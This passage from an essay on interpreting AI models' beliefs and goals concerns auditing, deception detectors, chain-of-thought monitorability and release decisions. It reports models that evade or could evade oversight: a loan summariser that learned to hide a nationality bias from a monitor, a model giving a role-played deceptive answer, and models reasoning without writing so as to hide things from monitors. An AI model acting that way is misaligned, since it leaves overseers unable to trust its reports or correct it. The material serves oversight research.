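Nobody could write a complete log of a system's attitudes, because the system could have endlessly many tacit beliefs. Chalmers suggests logging only the active or most important attitudes, or letting an inspector search for a particular kind. Ideally, the log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and to the mechanism that produced it.

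The entries can record any generalised attitude, a category that Chalmers extends even to thermostats. It includes states that are nothing like sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings. An entry for such a state might need new notation, because no English sentence expresses exactly what the map represents, but each entry still needs one correct content.

Feng and colleagues, whose 2024 work Chalmers describes, produced something like part of a log for small imaginary worlds. One probe finds people's names in a model's activations, and another finds countries. A third matches each name to a country by checking which items have matching values in one region of the activations. Together, the probes can produce whole claims, such as that Greg lives in Italy. This is an advance on a list of active concepts, but the researchers had to decide in advance to look for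 names and countries, and the method detects what a model represents as true, not any goals it may have.

The auditor of the recipe model would have to decide what to enter under "Goal". If the model wants approval, she should enter a high score. If it is playing a character, the goal belongs to the character. If it only represents the grader's taste, there is no such goal to enter. If all the facts support these descriptions equally well, any single entry would be arbitrary.

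### Testing a lie detector without agreed lies

Even where there is a fact about what a model wants, somebody has to check that the log records it correctly. Smith and colleagues examined this problem for a detector that looks only for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To measure such a detector's accuracy, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. These labels depend on what the model believed and intended, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough examples where this is clear.

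There are several kinds of deception in animals and people. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need the toilet may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and only this is strategic deception. You could test the dog by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical.

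The same doubt applies to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have concealed its bias on purpose, or just picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.

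Role-play also makes a model's intentions harder to determine. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it wrote the scene like a short story, in which it snapped to attention and kept its voice steady. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like those in the test, it very often named an AI safety researcher. It may have had no more intention of deceiving the President than an actor playing the part would.

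A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and they think it came to believe this. Its later claims to be Qwen look like lies, but ordinary questioning rarely got it to drop them. By contrast, after prompts like the one about the secret agent, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked.

Disputed labels make a detector's score hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 30 clear lies, 30 clearly honest answers and 40 pieces of role-play. A detector gets all 60 clear cases right and flags 30 of the 40 role-plays. It is 90 per cent accurate if role-play counts as deception and 70 per cent accurate if it doesn't. If there is no correct way to classify role-play, neither figure is the detector's true accuracy. Researchers can still report that the detector got every clear case right and flagged three quarters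 of the disputed ones.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem. One is to use the cases where a model's written reasoning includes an open plan to deceive. These can be labelled reliably, but a detector trained on them might only learn to recognise the written plan. Another is to train a false belief into a model with invented documents, but researchers then have to check whether the model really believes it. A third is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone, but this still requires checking what the model believes.

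They are more hopeful about studying agents that carry out real tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. They don't think the problem is insurmountable, and they blame the current examples more than the idea of a detector. Better follow-up tests would probably settle many of the disputed cases, but some might remain disputed however many tests anyone ran.

### What the three descriptions share

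Philosophers who study vague words handle the remaining cases with a method called *supervaluation*. Nothing settles exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but there are many acceptable places to draw the line. A man with no hair is bald wherever you draw it, so "he is bald" is true. For a man who is losing his hair, the answer depends on where you draw it, so "he is bald" is neither true nor false.

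An auditor can treat the acceptable interpretations of a model in the same way. A claim is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise.

| Claim | The model wants approval | It plays a character who does | It only represents the grader's taste | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents the grader as liking chocolate | True | True | True | True |
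| This representation makes chocolate more likely | True | True | True | True |
| The model has no information about the grader | False | False | False | False |
| The model itself wants approval | True | False | False | Neither |
| The model or its character wants approval | True | True | False | Neither |
| At least one of the three descriptions is correct | True | True | True | True |

The last row is odd because it is true that one of the three descriptions is correct, even though none of them is true on every interpretation. Similarly, "the model wants approval or it doesn't" is true on every interpretation, though neither half is. Some philosophers dislike this, but it helps an auditor. If she can show that the model would exaggerate a recipe's health benefits on each of the three descriptions, she can conclude that it would exaggerate them, and she doesn't have to decide which description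 to accept.

The results depend on which interpretations she accepts. Adding an interpretation can never make more claims true on all of them, and it may make fewer true. If she is unsure whether an interpretation is acceptable, the cautious choice is to include it and assert less. She will often be unsure, because the line between acceptable and unacceptable is itself vague. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out, twilight is the borderline between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. But she can't include every interpretation, because if she accepted ones as wild as the shuffled cities, no claim about chocolate or graders would be true on all of them.

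She should also try to rule out interpretations before comparing them. If the model is playing a character, telling it to drop any role should reduce the chocolate. If it wants approval, it might look for other ways to get a high score, such as praising the grader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who wrongly call a question indeterminate give up on it too soon. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable. A company might be tempted to call an awkward question about its model indeterminate before anyone has looked for evidence that could settle it.

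The weakness of this aim is that it often leaves undecided the claims people care about most. The auditor can't tell the company that the model wants approval or that it doesn't.

### Causes and predictions

The auditor might do better to ask what makes the model add chocolate. One causal claim is that the recipe depends on whether the model detects a grader. To test this, she could write some prompts that mention grading and some that don't, making half of each kind formal and half casual in case the model is only reacting to prompts that look like exams. Suppose she gets 100 recipes for each combination and counts how many contain chocolate.

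| Style of prompt | Mentions grading | Doesn't mention grading |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 62 | 11 |
| Casual | 58 | 9 |

Mentioning grading adds about 50 recipes with chocolate per hundred, and a formal style adds about 3. She could then suppress the activation pattern for graders on the prompts that mention grading. If the number falls to about 10, she has good evidence for the causal claim, which is compatible with all three descriptions of the model's motives.

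The claim requires a definite state that tracks graders. If prompts that mention a tax inspector also activate the pattern and lead to more chocolate, she should say that the model responds to officials in general. But she doesn't have to decide whether the state is a belief that a grader is present.

*Monitoring Monitorability* proposes tests that use the same idea to evaluate monitors that read a model's chain of thought. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, see how this affects the model's behaviour, and check whether a monitor can identify the effect from the written reasoning. Another kind of test uses outcomes visible in the output, such as whether an agent completed a secret side task. In both kinds, researchers label the correct answer based on what they changed or what the model did, so they don't have to decide first what the model believed. The labels can still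 be wrong, because it is often hard to tell from an agent's output whether it cheated.

In the paper, monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. Frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

Predictions need even less from the model's thoughts. Suppose the recipe model can also order ingredients, and the company wants to know how often it will buy something without permission. If the auditor runs it 300 times under conditions she has written down, and it never does so, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate under those conditions is below 1 per cent. A model with a rate of 1 per cent would get through 300 independent runs without a single unauthorised purchase only about 5 per cent of the time:

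0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

This confidence applies to a claim that is either true or false, but the claim is limited. A rate just under 1 per cent could still mean nearly 10,000 unauthorised purchases in a million uses. And if the model can distinguish tests from real use, the 300 runs provide little evidence about real use.

### What you lose without thoughts

An obvious objection is that attributing thoughts to a system is useful because it helps us predict the system's behaviour in new conditions. Chalmers accepts that someone could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm alone. But he thinks such an account would be very hard for people to understand, wouldn't explain why the system acted, and might miss generalisations. If you know that a chess program wants to win, you can predict something about what it will do in a position nobody has tested. A list of its replies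 to tested positions doesn't let you do that.

Likewise, someone who thinks the recipe model wants approval will expect it to flatter a new manager, which the table of chocolate counts gives them no reason to expect.

The auditor can still talk about what the model wants, using each description to make predictions without claiming that it is the only correct one. Where the three descriptions agree about a new situation, she can rely on the prediction about as much as she relies on the descriptions. Where they disagree, she can test them, for example by telling the model that its new manager loves walnuts. If walnuts start to appear in the recipes, the idea that the model represents only the grader's taste was too narrow. The earlier evidence would then have underdetermined the choice between that description and the others.

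This preserves most of what would be lost according to the objection, but only for situations that someone has thought of and can safely create. The descriptions might differ on what the model would do if it could take control of the company's servers. The auditor can imitate that situation, but the model may notice the imitation. A reliable account of the model's goals would be very valuable in that case, and repeated tests of ordinary recipes can't replace it.

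Smith and colleagues also consider avoiding claims about mental states altogether. A researcher could measure whether a model's behaviour changes as it becomes more obvious that it is being tested, or check whether its statements are false, regardless of what it believes. They think this might be more fruitful in practice, although it would not strictly be detecting deception, because deception involves beliefs and intentions.

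### Monitorability

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer*, which describes oversight that depends mostly on what AI systems do. It defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring should reveal mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. "Intended" here means intended by people, so a monitor can flag an agent for opening a forbidden file without first establishing why.

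In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) treat monitorability as how well monitors can catch an agent misbehaving. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make this possible while testing frontier models before release. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

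OpenAI relies partly on monitorability to justify continuing to train its models, and its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls it a core pillar of the company's safety cases. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company is still working towards a full safety case, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes a rigorous argument difficult.

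Monitors can use actions or activations, but OpenAI has so far also relied on chains of thought. Its researchers studied how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control their written reasoning. A model that is better at either could more easily keep something from a monitor. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI describes these abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. More of the evidence may then have to come from activations, where the problems of interpretation are worse.

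Monitorability doesn't avoid interpretation completely either. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence:

- training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers;
- strong evaluations suggest that it has no tendency to do so;
- it never tried to while the company was using it internally; and
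- monitors would notice any subversive reasoning.

The training claim is about the model's history, and the evaluation claim is mostly a prediction about its behaviour. It is harder to say what counts as trying. An agent that switches off a logging service may be trying to avoid oversight or to free up disk space. The claim about reasoning is harder still to verify, since the reasoning might be subversive on one acceptable interpretation and not on another. A developer could instead make a narrower claim, such as that no agent switched off a logging service without permission. This would be easier to verify, but it wouldn't cover forms of subversion that nobody had anticipated.

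### Putting commitments on record

Engineers can sometimes create a definite fact instead of searching for one, much as private notes gave the Hangman host a definite word. Suppose the recipe company makes its model write a plan before ordering ingredients, naming a supplier and a spending limit of £200. The model can't change the plan afterwards, and separate payment software blocks any order that doesn't fit it. The system's commitment is then definite, whatever is happening in the activations.

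An auditor would need to check that the software saved the plan before the first order, because the model could write a later plan to fit what it had already bought. She would also need to check that the plan controls the orders. To test this, she could change £200 to £150 in a copy of the system and see whether spending stops at £150.

An ordinary chain of thought is a much weaker record, because a model can write one plan there and carry out another, whereas the payment software will stop an order that breaks the recorded plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) still recommends monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It expects this to miss some misbehaviour, as other methods do, and warns that the method may stop working if developers don't take care to preserve it.

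The record covers only what the company thought to include, so the model could stay below £200 and still flatter the manager who sets the limit. And while "£200" leaves little room for interpretation, a recorded plan to buy "only what is necessary" could be as indeterminate as any thought.

### What a confidence level can attach to

A company about to release a model will probably want the auditor to state her confidence as a number. Suppose she writes that she is 80 per cent confident that the recipe model doesn't want approval. If there is a fact about what the model wants, 80 per cent is how likely she thinks the claim is to be true, but the number can't mean that if there is no such fact.

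The auditor doesn't know whether there is such a fact, so she should divide her confidence three ways. She might think there is a 20 per cent chance that all the facts would establish that the model wants approval, a 50 per cent chance that they would establish that it doesn't, and a 30 per cent chance that they would leave it indeterminate:

0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1

Her confidence that the model doesn't want approval is then 50 per cent. If she adds the 30 per cent for there being no fact and reports 80, she is counting that possibility as a case where the model doesn't want approval. Sharing the 30 per cent equally between the other two possibilities would give 65 per cent, which isn't the probability of any particular claim.

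The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ferry. If you accept that your ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you have to accept that you don't know it is seaworthy and aren't entitled to believe that it is. But you could still be 99 per cent confident that the hull won't leak in two-metre waves. Similarly, the auditor can be highly confident about how often the model adds chocolate when it detects a grader, how often a monitor catches unauthorised orders, and anything else that is true on every acceptable interpretation.

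The company could also settle the question by declaring that a model "wants approval" if mentioning a grader changes more than 20 recipes in a hundred. That would produce a clear answer, but perhaps to a different question. If you cut off one head of a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? You can settle this by declaring that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but then you have changed the question. The company's definition is fine as long as the company doesn't go back to the ordinary meaning when it talks to customers.

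### Deciding whether to release the model

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) considers how to make decisions when the relevant facts are indeterminate. In its example, a man called Alpha is about to enter a machine. Omega will walk out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha pays a small sum now, which Alpha could otherwise spend on a last party. Alpha cares only about himself, so paying benefits him only if he will be Omega.

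| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the broker | +100 | −100 |
| Have the party | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha a 50 per cent chance of survival, the expected value of paying would be 0 and that of having the party would be −40, so he should pay. But when it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, he has no probabilities with which to calculate expected values. On Williams's theory, Alpha may settle the matter arbitrarily, so he might pay on one occasion and refuse an identical offer on another, but once he has settled it, his choice limits what he can do later. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to this theory and argues more generally that what is rational for you now never essentially depends on how your attitudes fit together over time.

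The recipe company is mostly in an easier position than Alpha, because it cares mainly about what its model will do, whereas Alpha cares about exactly the thing that is indeterminate. If the three descriptions fit all the facts, including how the model would behave in every situation, the model will do the same amount of harm whichever description anyone prefers. If they predict different amounts of harm, some fact about the model's behaviour would help decide between them. The company just doesn't know that fact, so it can weigh each possible harm by its probability, as usual.

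Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the released model will mislead customers about allergens to get a better score. The company values a well-behaved model at +50 and puts the harm at −1,000 if nobody stops it. Without a monitor, the average is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55

With a monitor that has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the model before it does any harm, the average is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = +40

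On these figures, releasing the model is worthwhile only if the monitor's chance of success is above 55 per cent. That chance matters far more than whether the model "really" wants approval, and it could fall as models become harder to monitor. The company can also learn more before it exposes many people to the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar process, in which the company contains models during research and monitors them closely in internal use before releasing them to the public.

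Indeterminacy does matter to the decision if the company has made a promise about thoughts. Suppose it has promised customers never to release a model that wants approval more than it wants to be accurate. If it is indeterminate whether this model does, the company is in Alpha's position, and averaging won't help. The company would struggle to defend settling the matter arbitrarily in its own favour, because its customers would bear the risk. As with the ferry, the honest course is to say that it doesn't know that the model meets the promise, and either hold the model back or make a different promise that it can verify.

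If the company releases the model on the grounds that only a character wants approval, it should be consistent and not treat that character's promise to be careful about allergens as the model's own.
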